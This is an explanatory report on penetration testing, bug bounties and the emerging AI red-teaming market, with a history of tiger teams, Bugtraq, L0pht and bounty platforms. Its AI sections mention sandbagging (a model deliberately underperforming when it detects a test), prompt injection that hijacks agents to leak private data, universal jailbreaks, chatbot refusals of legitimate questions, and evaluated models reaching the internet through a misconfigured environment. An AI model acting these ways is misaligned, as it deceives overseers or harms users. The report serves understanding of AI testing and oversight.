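# Penetration testing and bug bounties as a precedent for the AI red-teaming market

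## Penetration tests, bug bounties and AI red-teaming: what each one sells

Penetration testers attack a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its flaws before criminals do. Organisations usually buy this work from specialist firms. Many also run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. A related service, AI red-teaming, has developed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. AI red-teamers try to make an AI model or application behave in harmful, insecure or unintended ways.

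In ordinary software, testers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do something the system's owner did not intend to allow. A common one occurs on websites that copy visitors' input directly into a database query. A visitor who enters database commands instead of a surname can make the database run them, and perhaps read every customer's record.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system and report its flaws, within a written scope that sets the targets, methods, duration and access given to the testers. The US standards institute NIST, in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), distinguishes such a test from a vulnerability scan, in which a program checks a system against a list of known flaws and reports possible matches, many of them false. A penetration tester exploits a flaw to confirm that it exists,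 then tries to combine it with others, since several flaws that a scanner rates as minor can add up to a serious one. This takes skilled labour and can harm the system, so NIST suggested that one test a year, with cheaper scans in between, may be enough.

A red team has the broader job of imitating a particular adversary to test an organisation's defences as a whole, including whether the defenders notice the attack and how they respond. NIST's glossary entry *red team* reproduces the official US definition, which gives the aim as showing both the impact of a successful attack and what works for the defenders. In practice, people in the trade blur these terms. CREST (2022), a body that accredits testing firms, acknowledged in its guidance on penetration tests that the term lacks a clear definition and that people often misunderstand it. A buyer who asks for "a pen test" may therefore receive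 anything from an automated scan to weeks of expert work.

### One test, from the first call to the retest

Suppose a government department wants a new online service tested. MHCLG's *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, the UK housing ministry's instructions to its own staff, explains the client's side of the job. Pen Test Partners' *G-Cloud 15 Lot 3 Cloud Support* (2026), the service description of a large British testing firm, covers the supplier's side.

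The department gives three months' notice, then agrees with the testers on dates, the addresses and code to attack, and any areas of special concern, such as whether an intruder could bypass the login page. They also agree on exclusions, usually infrastructure that belongs to another company and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. A consultant then writes a scope of works that gives the duration, the cost and the grade of tester. The price is the number of days multiplied by a day rate, so testing a small target can cost very little. Claranet (2024), another supplier to the UK government, gives the example of one day to test and one day to write up.

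Much of a test's quality is fixed at this point, before anyone has looked at the system. A customer who buys two days of testing gets two days of searching, however many flaws there are. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), tells customers to agree a realistic amount of time and urges them not to treat the test as a "tick-box exercise".

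The client next signs an authorisation form and prepares for the test. MHCLG tells its teams to build a separate copy of the live service, create temporary accounts for the testers, give them architecture diagrams and let their machines through the firewall. The accounts let the testers spend their few days on what lies behind the login page, which a real attacker may have months to get past.

The testers then gather information about the target, list the machines and services that respond, and compare them with databases of known vulnerabilities. They try to exploit what they find. A successful exploit often gives only partial access, which they use to gather more information and attack further. NIST draws this as a loop between discovery and attack. The testers report any critical flaw immediately, and MHCLG advises a meeting at the end of each day.

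Pen Test Partners promises a written report within five working days of finishing a test. The report lists every vulnerability with a risk score and a recommended fix, and the tester is available to talk the client through it. The department's staff then triage the findings, ranking them by severity and deciding what to repair first. They can book a retest to check that the repairs hold, though MHCLG asks for one only "if needed". The testers can't make a client repair anything, so a department can buy a thorough test and remain as exposed as before if it doesn't act on the report.

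### Paying for flaws instead of days

Unlike a penetration test, a bug bounty pays researchers only for what they find. The company publishes a list of what it wants outsiders to look for and what it will pay, and researchers do the work at their own expense. Many companies hire a bounty platform, such as HackerOne, to run the programme and supply the researchers. Someone must also triage the reports, which means checking each one for validity, duplication and severity before any payment.

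The company sets the rules for what counts as a valid report. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which focuses on AI-specific safety problems, accepts reports of text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, but only if the hijack works at least half the time. Under that rule, a researcher whose attack works one time in five earns nothing for it, even though the problem is real.

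Most rewards are modest. Tom Quinn reported on the news site DIGIT that OpenAI's separate security bounty had paid for 417 bugs, and that payouts over the previous three months averaged $590.95. Anthropic had offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. Price differences this large steer researchers towards the problems a company most wants to know about.

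A company that runs a bug bounty pays nothing for work that finds no flaws, which is the main attraction, but it has no assurance of coverage. A penetration tester who finds nothing can still list what they tried. When a bounty brings in no reports about part of a product, the company cannot tell whether that part is secure or whether nobody looked.

### AI red-teaming and its two kinds of buyer

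AI companies took the term "red-teaming" from cybersecurity, which had taken it from Cold War military exercises, and its meaning loosened along the way. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that much AI red-teaming involves no hacking in the usual sense, because testers type requests in ordinary language to try to get a chatbot to break its restrictions. CSET argued that this focus on prompts favours safety (preventing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (protecting the model from theft or tampering). It concluded that, without a shared definition, saying a model has been red-teamed does not establish that it is safe or secure. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, likewise found the relation of AI red-teaming to penetration tests and bug bounties unsettled, and described a workforce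 that ranges from salaried staff and specialist firms to crowdworkers and volunteers.

"AI red-teaming" covers two markets whose customers want different things. Application testing means red-teaming a product, such as a company's chatbot, that usually runs on another firm's model. Frontier evaluation means testing the most capable models for dangerous capabilities, misaligned behaviour or weak safeguards, usually on behalf of the company that developed them.

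One example of application testing is AskMax, a chatbot that the operator of Singapore's Changi Airport runs to answer travellers' questions. In 2025 the operator joined a pilot scheme that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms, two of which tested AskMax. According to the AI Verify Foundation's case study, *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), PRISM Eval used an automated red-teaming tool to map the chatbot's responses in six areas, while Guardrails AI ran it through large numbers of simulated conversations. The simulations looked for invented facts, toxic content and refusals to answer legitimate questions. Such refusals are of no use to an attacker, but they matter to an airport that relies on the chatbot to help travellers.

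AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), the main report on the scheme, lists accuracy and robustness, compliance with industry rules, and content safety as the risks that interested most of the other participants. Security ranked much lower. Each organisation chose which risks to test, so the pilot is good evidence of what buyers want from application testing. It doesn't show how well the testers did the work, because the organisers did not ask to see the results.

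Commercial AI red-teaming looks much like a penetration test. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming*, for example, includes about a week of scoping, a workshop on likely threats, and a project of 15 or 30 days, according to its product documentation. On its sales page, HackerOne promises "audit-ready" reporting, which it can match to standards such as SOC 2, a common framework for auditing a supplier's security controls, and ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI systems.

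Frontier evaluation works differently. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI had outside organisations test its capacity for long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists several of these tests, including one by METR, a research organisation, that measures how long a task a model can complete, and a virology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity group. The security firm Irregular also published an assessment. The evaluators received early versions of the model, some with safeguards removed. Several could read the model's written reasoning, which helped them check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.

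OpenAI grants this access under a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody can buy it on the open market. It offers every evaluator payment or free use of its models, and states that no payment depends on the result. Some evaluators decline the money. All of them must get written approval of their findings before they publish anything based on an unreleased model. OpenAI says it reviews findings for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved critical technical work by several groups, but the company being evaluated still decides what can be published. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says the purpose of such work is to provide additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, which are largely the developer's own claims.

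### Five questions about each service

| | Penetration test | Bug bounty | AI application testing | Frontier evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays?** | The system's owner | The product's owner, often through a platform | The company that deploys the product | The developer, if the evaluator accepts payment |
| **Who sets the scope?** | Owner and tester, within the owner's budget | The owner, in published rules | The deployer picks the risks, the tester designs the tests | The developer controls access, the evaluator brings the methods |
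| **What triggers payment?** | Days of work | A valid, new flaw | A project of agreed length that ends in a report | The work itself, whatever the result |
| **Who reads the result?** | The owner's staff, sometimes an auditor or public body | Triage staff at the owner or platform | The deployer, and often its auditors | The developer, then the public if the developer approves |
| **Who is harmed by a poor test?** | The owner and the people whose data it holds | Users of the product | Customers who rely on the product, and the deployer | Potentially anyone, including people who never use the model |

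In all four columns, a poor test can harm people other than the organisation that pays for it. That organisation bears some of the harm, but much of it falls on people who had no say in the scope and will never see the report. The law sometimes makes the organisation compensate them for part of it. Gillespie and colleagues mention Air Canada, which was held liable in 2024 for a false statement its customer-service chatbot made to a passenger. In frontier evaluation, more people can be harmed, and the test itself can cause damage. OpenAI has disclosed that a misconfigured environment at Irregular let models under evaluation reach the public internet.

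Buyers also have trouble judging what they bought. A short list of findings may mean that the system is sound or that the tester was weak, and a client who hired outsiders because it lacked expertise will struggle to tell which. A bounty partly avoids this problem because the client can check each flaw before paying for it. Another remedy, which ordinary commercial clients lack, is to have a second, more expert reader review the report. Firms in the NCSC's CHECK scheme, which sets standards for tests of British government systems and critical infrastructure, must send most of their reports to the NCSC, whose staff review a sample for quality.

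### What the older trade can show about the newer one

Software testing moved from volunteers to consultancies and bounty platforms, and companies came to buy much of it to meet compliance requirements. Checkbox testing is the low end of that market, where a company buys a test to get a certificate or report, regardless of what the testers find. Does AI testing face the same incentives?

In application testing, the AI market already closely resembles the older one. Naz Bozdemir's HackerOne guide, *How to Choose the Right AI Testing Approach*, recommends that companies with a simple chatbot buy an add-on to an existing penetration test. It recommends that companies with more at stake buy a separate, checklist-driven AI penetration test together with red-teaming, and that those whose AI agents act on live systems add a bounty. This is a vendor's advice about its own products, so it is weak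 evidence of what works, but it shows sellers applying the older trade's product range and language of compliance evidence to AI.

Frontier evaluation is a harder case because its customers are the few companies that build the most capable models. An evaluator who falls out with one of them loses access to models that no other client can provide. Pressure on quality is therefore more likely to come through control over access and permission to publish than through day rates.

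A historical precedent can help here by exposing a mechanism. Suppose that buyers cannot judge the quality of a test, that most of the harm from a bad one falls on others, and that a regulator or customer demands proof that a test took place. Sellers who compete on price will then tend to offer the shortest test that produces the proof. This reasoning is not specific to software, and anyone can check whether each condition holds in the AI market.

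The history of penetration testing can't be used to predict when demand for AI testing will arrive or how large the market will be. The timing of demand for penetration tests depended on particular laws, contracts and breaches, and AI testing will have its own. Penetration testing is also only one case. The outcome could be different if buyers learn to tell good AI tests from bad, or if regulators read the reports and reject thin ones, because the mechanism depends on neither happening.

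## From government test teams to hacker consultancies, 1970–2004

In the 1960s computers were so expensive that many people had to share one, using time-sharing systems that switched rapidly between their jobs. This created a security problem for the US military. When a Top Secret analyst and a clerk with a lower clearance worked on the same computer, guards and locked doors could not keep the clerk out of the analyst's files, so the military had to rely on the computer's software. Penetration testing grew out of attempts to find out whether that software worked.

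### What the tiger teams could prove

In 1967 the Pentagon set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation to study the security of shared computers. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) concluded that existing technology could protect a computer whose users all held clearances and worked at guarded terminals. The task force knew of no way to protect one that also served uncleared users at unguarded terminals over ordinary communication lines.

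The task force wanted experts to certify every machine before it held classified data. It recommended using experts who had not designed, built or maintained the system, and it wanted some unannounced penetration attempts on sensitive systems. It also proposed installing a program in each computer that would keep trying to violate the security controls. If the program succeeded, the computer would withhold all information from its users until staff had assessed the problem.

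The task force called it "almost impossible" to identify and protect against every way a system might fail. It suggested that certifiers list each component with a security function, estimate how likely it was to fail, and combine the estimates into an overall probability of a leak. A responsible official could then decide whether to accept the risk. This method suits accidental faults, but an attacker looks for the one case the designers overlooked, and a low failure rate in normal use is weak evidence that such a case is hard to find.

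*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of an Air Force panel concerned mainly with deliberate attackers. By then, groups known as tiger teams were attacking computer systems to demonstrate their weaknesses. Their targets included standard commercial systems and systems that engineers had supposedly made secure, and as far as the panel knew, no tiger team had yet failed.

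The panel nevertheless thought tiger teams a questionable way to test security. Results depend heavily on the attackers' skill, and repairing the flaws they find gives no assurance that they found them all. If a team fails to break in, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

Anderson described a recent case in which engineers made over 250 changes to a large computer's operating system after a successful break-in. Both the computer's user and its manufacturer tested the result. The work took 10 to 15 person-years. In a second exercise, testers broke into the repaired system with less than one person-week of effort.

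The panel also estimated what an owner would have to spend on each type of system, and what an attacker would then have to spend to break in:

| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrites parts of the system | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigns the whole system | $10 million | Attack blocked |

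On these figures, half a million dollars of repairs raised the attacker's costs by only $5,000. The panel was asking the Air Force to fund a research programme, so it had a reason to make repairs look futile, but the failure of those 250 changes supports its case. The panel wanted the Air Force to build new systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use data. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, and small enough for its designers to prove it worked correctly. That proof would replace a tiger team's failure to break in as the evidence of security.

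Computer scientists came to call the older approach "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994), a survey of the field, called the task unending in most cases. But Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, described a successful attack on a major time-sharing system and defended such tests as cost-effective until better designs arrived. They also stressed how much testers could learn from such a project. This is consistent with Anderson, because a test can improve a system by exposing flaws that someone then repairs, even though it can't certify that the system is secure.

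### The Air Force breaks into Multics

Roger Schell, the Air Force major who managed Anderson's study, was also testing Multics himself. Honeywell now sold this computer system, whose designers had made security a goal from the start. The Air Force wanted to use one Multics machine in the Pentagon for both Secret and Top Secret work. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes the tests, which ran from March 1972 to June 1973.

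The test was partly an attempt to change Honeywell's mind. The Air Force had proposed a research project to strengthen Multics, and Honeywell had declined because it considered the system secure enough. In *Thirty Years Later*, a commentary on their original report, Karger and Schell (2002) recalled that they did the work to provide evidence that Multics needed improvement.

The testers estimated that their successful attacks took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. One flaw was that the most protected part of Multics did not properly check requests from ordinary programs, so a user could make it read or change protected data. Finding and exploiting this flaw took about 30 hours. The testers also forged user identities, reached the password file and reset the dates that showed when someone had last opened or changed a file. They judged that a recent computer science graduate with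 nine months' experience of Multics could have done the same.

Their most troubling experiment involved a trap door, a hidden change that lets an attacker back in later. They planted a harmless one in the copy of Multics that developers used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Honeywell distributed it to the Pentagon. Nobody noticed the trap door until about a year after the report came out, when auditors at General Motors found an odd error message.

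A trap door of this kind opens only for someone who enters a secret key, so a tester who doesn't know the key is very unlikely to find it. Karger and Schell argued in 2002 that authorised hacking was useless against such trap doors, though they thought it could find other kinds of flaw. One of them worked in an IBM laboratory that did ethical hacking.

Several of the team's precautions resemble the terms of a modern penetration test. The Air Force bought computer time under contracts that stated it would be used for security testing, which settled whether the tests were legal. To avoid doing real harm, the testers stored decrypted passwords in a safe approved for Top Secret material, kept their attack programs encrypted when not in use, and first tried their attacks on a duplicate system at another Air Force site. Typing errors still crashed the MIT machine twice.

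The Air Force withheld the report until the flaws it described had been repaired, but its authors opposed permanent secrecy. They complained that managers of broken systems rarely let anyone publish the details. They thought this secrecy did nothing to stop a sophisticated attacker and kept other engineers from working on a solution. Their compromise, delaying publication until after the repairs, is close to what is now called coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it once the vendor has had time to fix it.

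Honeywell presented the test as an endorsement. It announced in a Phoenix newspaper that the Air Force had found some problems, that all of them were fixed, and that the Air Force now "certified" the security of Multics. Karger and Schell called this false. They had concluded that Multics was more secure than its rivals but still not secure, and that patches could not make it secure. The episode was an early case of a vendor using a test to claim a certification that the testers never gave.

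The test led Honeywell to add a set of security enhancements to the standard product, and in 1985 the US government's National Computer Security Center gave Multics one of its higher security ratings. The larger project to rebuild Multics around a small, provable core ended in August 1976, when the Air Force stopped all its computer security work. By the testers' account, the project had been going well and had cost little.

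### Bugtraq and the argument for publishing flaws

In the 1990s a different group took up the argument against secrecy. *From subversives to CEOs*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes how hackers who shared flaws as a hobby, and in some cases broke into systems illegally, became paid security experts. The article is abridged from a longer study, *Wearing Many Hats*, which Goerzen and Coleman based on archives and dozens of interviews. Their history therefore relies on the memories of people who ended up doing well. Adam Shostack, a security specialist who was there for much of it, wrote in a Shostack + Friends Blog post, also titled *Wearing Many Hats*, that they had done a great job, though he had one minor objection.

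At the start of the decade, system administrators could learn about new flaws from the advisories of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT staff processed each report before publishing it and sometimes removed information, so the advisories were often vague. Administrators might learn that a program was unsafe but not how an attack worked, which made it hard to check whether a particular machine was exposed.

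On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin launched Bugtraq, a public mailing list for discussing security flaws in detail. At first nobody screened the messages. The first message in the archive, from a hacker named Peter Shipley, was about a recent CERT advisory. A mathematician at the University of Florida thanked him for giving exactly the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". Soon people at NASA and at MITRE, a research contractor to the US government, were posting alongside hackers with addresses at domains such as crimelab.com.

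Bugtraq became a centre of the full disclosure movement, whose supporters wanted researchers to publish vulnerabilities in detail. They argued that underground attackers already knew many of the methods, so secrecy mainly kept defenders ignorant. They said publication would help users protect themselves, let administrators check their systems before attackers reached them, and put pressure on vendors to fix the flaws.

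Opponents replied that full disclosure gave attackers help they would not otherwise have had. Some called the pressure on vendors a form of extortion.

Much of this dispute depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw, which is often impossible to find out. If they do, publishing it helps defenders catch up, but if they don't, it gives many more people a working attack while most machines are still exposed. Waiting until the vendor has a repair ready, as with Multics, avoids much of that harm, but this requires a vendor willing to make the repair, and hackers had little reason to wait for companies that ignored them.

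In June 1995 Chasin began screening messages to Bugtraq because of what he called a "ridiculous amount of noise". Moderation later helped keep out stolen credit card numbers and attack programs that contained hidden malicious code.

The list also served as a public record of the hackers' skill. Readers could see who had found a flaw, and anyone with the right system could check whether it was real. This gave companies that wanted to hire a tester some evidence of ability, which they could not easily judge themselves. Some hackers began to sign with their real names to claim credit for their work. Others kept their handles, but they too increasingly presented themselves as "security researchers".

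A select group of hackers also won legitimacy by working with journalists and popularising new terms, according to Coleman's account in *Security by Spectacle*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk on the study. They sorted themselves into "white hats", who cooperated with vendors and the security establishment, and "black hats", who used their attacks without permission, with "grey hats" between the two. The labels let employers hire one hacker without appearing to approve of all of them.

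### The campaign over Windows NT

Microsoft was the hackers' favourite target. It was marketing Windows NT, its operating system for business, as a more secure alternative to Unix. By 1997 Windows NT had so many known flaws that Russ Cooper, a security consultant, started a separate mailing list for them. Goerzen and Coleman's interviewees remembered Microsoft stonewalling and leaving the flaws unfixed.

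In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released pwdump, a program that let anyone with administrator access copy the hashed passwords from a Windows NT machine. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a computer can't directly reverse, but an attacker can scramble millions of guesses the same way and see which ones match.

L0phtCrack, a program by the Boston hacker group L0pht, automated password guessing. Windows NT made this easier because, to remain compatible with older Microsoft software, it also stored a weaker version of each password, converted to capital letters and split into two seven-character halves. An attacker could guess each half separately, which takes far less work than guessing a fourteen-character password whole.

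Microsoft said that pwdump had not exposed a security flaw and that customers should protect their administrator accounts. The program was indeed useless without such an account, but most of the security community still regarded what it exposed as a flaw. An intruder who recovered other people's passwords could log in as them and try the same passwords on other machines.

The dispute grew more heated that summer at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, where a hacker known as Hobbit listed problems in Microsoft's products. Paul Leach, Microsoft's director of NT architecture, interrupted from the audience to say that Hobbit had one of them wrong. A few days later, Microsoft employees quietly met Hobbit and two other prominent critics over a meal that participants came to call "The Dinner".

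Soon afterwards Microsoft's marketing director for NT told a trade newspaper that hackers did a service and that the company was listening. Yobie Benjamin, one of the guests, thought the dinner was a good first effort. Another guest, the L0pht member Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, nearly walked out after seven minutes and had the impression that the Microsoft employees had been forced to come. A couple of weeks later L0pht sent out a new version of L0phtCrack with a long message that mixed technical detail and insults.

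The campaign continued for years. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, a program that let an attacker take control of a Windows computer with little effort, and made sure the press noticed. Hackers had often come before officials as suspects, but in May 1998 a US Senate committee invited seven members of L0pht to testify as experts. They testified under their hacker names and told the senators they could shut down the internet in half an hour.

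By 2002 Bill Gates had made security Microsoft's "highest priority", and the company was hiring people from the community that had attacked it. A L0pht member described the new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". One of the hires was Window Snyder, from the Boston hacker scene, who helped open Microsoft to outside researchers and hosted a conference for them called BlueHat.

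The hackers were only partly responsible for this change. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft software and disrupted its customers' businesses, which gave the company an urgent commercial reason to act. The hackers' campaign had probably helped by showing that the flaws were real and by making the critics known to the people who later wanted to hire them. Goerzen and Coleman also credit public disclosure with pushing companies to address their flaws proactively, partly through early experiments with bug bounties.

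### L0pht joins @stake

Demand for security work rose sharply at the end of the 1990s. Internet companies had money to spend, and fear that the Y2K bug would cause errors in older computers when the year 2000 began had made executives pay attention to software faults. In January 2000 L0pht joined @stake, a new security consultancy with $10 million of venture capital. L0pht's members, who had built their reputation by embarrassing software companies in public, now worked for a firm that needed such companies as clients.

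Consultancies offered hackers a salary and legal protection. A contract gave them permission to attack systems they could otherwise have gone to prison for accessing. A client could also give them source code, test accounts and time with its engineers, none of which an outsider could count on. The client normally decided who saw the results.

Microsoft became one of @stake's clients. The relationship suited both sides as long as the consultants reported their criticisms privately.

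In September 2003 Dan Geer, @stake's chief technology officer, and six co-authors argued in a paper called *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. When nearly everyone runs the same operating system, an attacker who finds one flaw can attack nearly everyone at once, much as a single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety of crop. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included Microsoft's competitors, published the paper. A day later @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there.

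@stake explained the dismissal by saying that it had not approved Geer's part in the paper and did not share the paper's opinions. Microsoft denied any involvement in the dismissal. A few months later, Geer told the Associated Press that losing his job had brought the paper's argument far more attention.

These accounts do not settle why @stake acted. Many employers would object if a senior executive signed an attack on a client, especially one published by a group that represented the client's rivals. Even a firm with no commercial tie to Microsoft might have disciplined him for signing such an attack without permission. But @stake dismissed him quickly and Microsoft was a client, so many people in the field suspected a commercial motive.

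Even if Microsoft's denial is entirely true, the case still matters to the testing trade. A consultancy that depends on large software vendors can decide, without pressure from any of them, that public criticism is too risky. Its staff can conclude the same after watching a colleague lose his job. Several of Geer's co-authors ran their own firms or worked independently, so they did not have to take the same risk.

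The case is weaker evidence about testers' freedom to report individual flaws, because *CyberInsecurity* revealed no secrets from @stake's work for Microsoft and no new vulnerabilities. It presented an argument about market power that anyone could have made from public information. A duty of confidentiality to a client would not ordinarily cover such an argument, but Geer still faced consequences for making it because @stake worked for Microsoft.

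### The sales of 2004

Within a year of Geer's dismissal, large security companies were buying the best-known hacker consultancies. In August 2004, the antivirus company McAfee agreed to pay $86 million for Foundstone. George Kurtz, Stuart McClure and others had founded the firm in 1999, the same year Kurtz and McClure published *Hacking Exposed*, a popular handbook of attack methods. Foundstone sold consulting and training, but McAfee mainly wanted its software for finding and tracking vulnerabilities across a company's network.

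That preference reflects the economics of the trade. A consultancy can sell only as many days as its testers can work, and its testers can resign. A software company can sell to thousands of customers without hiring staff at the same rate. Larger companies have since been drawn to firms that test AI systems for the same reason.

Symantec, McAfee's main rival, announced in September 2004 that it would buy @stake. The deal ended @stake's independence less than five years after L0pht joined it.

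Many of the testers soon moved on. In 2004 Alex Stamos and several other former @stake consultants founded the testing firm iSEC Partners. Two former L0pht members, Chris Wysopal and Christien Rioux, founded Veracode in 2006 to search software for flaws automatically, using technology that originated at @stake. Katie Moussouris went from @stake to Symantec and later to Microsoft, where she worked on the company's relations with outside researchers, as Snyder had before her. Kurtz and McClure spent years at McAfee before each co-founded another security company.

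These careers spread the hackers' methods beyond the original firms. People who had learned to attack software at L0pht or @stake went on to do it inside vendors, or trained others to do it in new consultancies. Microsoft, which had once denied that pwdump exposed a flaw, employed people to find such problems before customers did. This benefited the public, because those employees were well placed to get the flaws repaired.

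Paid testing reduced publication. On Bugtraq, a researcher could tell every user of a product about a flaw. A consultant who found the same flaw during a paid test usually reported it to the client, who could fix it quietly or leave it alone. The client's customers might never learn that the test had taken place. Buyers also lost some useful information about the testers, because outsiders could not judge a tester's skill from confidential reports as they could from mailing list posts.

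Independent researchers and academics kept publishing, so the public still got some of this information. The restriction mainly affected people with paid access to a vendor's systems, who were often the best informed. Karger and Schell had similar access to Multics, including its source code, but they could publish a report that embarrassed Honeywell because they worked for the Air Force, which was buying the system and wanted its faults known.

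## Bug bounties and the platforms that run them, 1995–2025

Hackers who did not join the consultancies could publish a flaw or report it to the vendor, but usually neither earned them any money. A bug bounty let them sell the flaw to the vendor, on terms the vendor set.

### Netscape offers $1,000

Throughout 1995, newspapers ran front-page stories about bugs in Netscape Navigator, an early web browser. According to *Implementation Flaws*, part of a book on web security, the stories damaged public confidence so badly that Netscape decided to pay people who reported bugs. On 10 October 1995, it announced the Netscape Bugs Bounty, which covered test versions of Navigator 2.0.

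*Bugs Bounty* (1995), a post to the cypherpunks mailing list signed "Alice de 'nonymous", quotes the rules of Netscape's bug bounty at length, with sarcastic comments. Netscape offered $1,000 to the first person to report a severe security bug that its staff could reproduce. A lesser security bug earned an item from the company's shop. People who reported other severe bugs entered a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. Alice estimated that all 50 mugs together cost Netscape about as much as one of its shares. Netscape decided which bugs were severe, owned every entry, and did not promise to answer every question.

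Bounty programmes still use much the same terms. Normally, only the first person to report a bug earns the bounty, and the company that receives the report decides what the bug is worth.

*Netscape Bug Bounty* (zen-parse, 2003), a message to another security mailing list, reports that Netscape was still offering cash in October 2003. The following August, the Mozilla Foundation, which had inherited Netscape's browser code, announced its own bounty in *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004). It offered $500 for each critical security bug, funded by the software company Linspire and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth.

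### Brokers and the protest of 2009

Most vendors still paid nothing. A researcher who wanted money could sell details of a flaw to a broker, a security company that passed them to the vendor. Two well-known brokers, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), could use the details to warn or protect their own customers before the vendor released a fix.

By 2010, Charlie Miller, a former National Security Agency researcher, had earned tens of thousands of dollars from such brokers, some of it from Pwn to Own, a ZDI hacking contest with a $10,000 first prize. He told the security journalist Krebs (2010) that he liked the brokers because they paid researchers for their effort and spared them from arguing with the vendor.

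Others thought the brokers had too much power over prices. sinan (2009), a contributor to the Dailydave mailing list, complained that ZDI and iDefense both ran the market and were its only buyers. He wanted open sales, and accused Microsoft's staff of praising the brokers while going to great lengths to stop a flaw from being auctioned on eBay.

In March 2009 Miller was speaking at CanSecWest, a hacker conference, when Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign that read "NO MORE FREE BUGS". According to SC Media's *Software bug researchers hunt green*, the sign was improvised but the grievance was years old. Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors* explained that researchers often spent days or weeks on a flaw and then gave it to the vendor for nothing. Some did this as a sideline to another job, and others to promote the security company that employed them.

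The next month, in *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, Miller (2009) urged other researchers to stop giving their work away, arguing that companies would never value what they got for free. In a later message, Miller (2009) called ZDI a stopgap and suggested that the big vendors pay into a common fund, perhaps held at CERT, to reward independent researchers.

Some in the field believed that researchers had a moral duty to give vendors details of the flaws they found for free, a view that *Hugs Not Bugs* (Sutton, 2009) set out in response to the protest. This argument is strongest once a researcher has found a flaw, since keeping quiet leaves users exposed. It's a much weaker reason to go looking for flaws. Nobody owes a software company weeks of unpaid searching, and if researchers stop looking, the flaws remain for someone else to find.

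Google and Facebook launched heavily publicised bounty programmes in the early 2010s, and Etsy, GitHub and Microsoft started theirs later in the decade, according to *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025). AI companies have since offered bounties too. The timing is consistent with the protest having had an effect, but it doesn't show that the protest changed anyone's mind.

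Bounty platforms found a market among smaller companies, which lacked Google's security staff and its fame among hackers. Bugcrowd launched in 2011 and HackerOne in 2012, according to a 2020 investigation of the business by the trade publication CSO.

### Hack the Pentagon

In 2016 the US Department of Defense invited hackers to look for flaws in its systems, in a widely reported event called Hack the Pentagon. Plantin and Hurel credit the event with making bug bounties respectable. A bank or retailer could more easily justify letting strangers attack its systems once an organisation as security-conscious as the Pentagon had done so.

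The pilot cost $150,000 and produced 138 actionable reports in its first 24 days, or about $1,090 per report. Earlier penetration tests had reportedly cost far more and produced perhaps ten reports, some too vague to act on. These figures come from interviews in a report by Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens, as relayed in a reader's comment on Schneier's *An Examination of the Bug Bounty Marketplace* (2022).

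These figures are weak evidence that bounties work better than penetration tests. A count of reports doesn't measure how serious the flaws were. Hundreds of people searching public websites will probably find many small problems, but a single route into a sensitive network, which a consultant might take two weeks to find, may matter more. The figures also don't show that both groups attacked the same systems. They do suggest that a crowd can quickly find flaws in exposed systems that earlier testers had missed or never examined.

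### How a platform handles a bug

A company that hires a platform first chooses between a public programme, which anyone can join, and a private one. For a private programme, the platform invites selected researchers, known in the trade as hunters, who usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Private programmes became very common. Bugcrowd told CSO that 90% of its programmes were invitation-only. Synack, a smaller platform, ran only private programmes and accepted about 20% of the hunters who applied.

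The platform then helps the client write the scope and a bounty table, which gives a price or price range for each level of severity. These documents can be long. Walshe's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, reports a median policy length of 1,019 words for programmes on platforms and 234 for those that companies ran themselves.

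Hunters choose a programme, search for flaws and submit a report on each one, explaining how to reproduce it. The client can triage the reports with its own staff or pay the platform extra to do it. Triagers reject reports that are out of scope, that they can't reproduce, or that only repeat the output of a scanning program. They also look for duplicates, and a hunter who reports a flaw even five minutes after someone else usually gets nothing.

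If the report is valid and new, the triagers assess the flaw's severity, typically with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard numerical scoring method. Severity can greatly affect the bounty. In Walshe's data, the highest bounty was $200,000 for a critical flaw and $15,000 for a flaw one grade lower.

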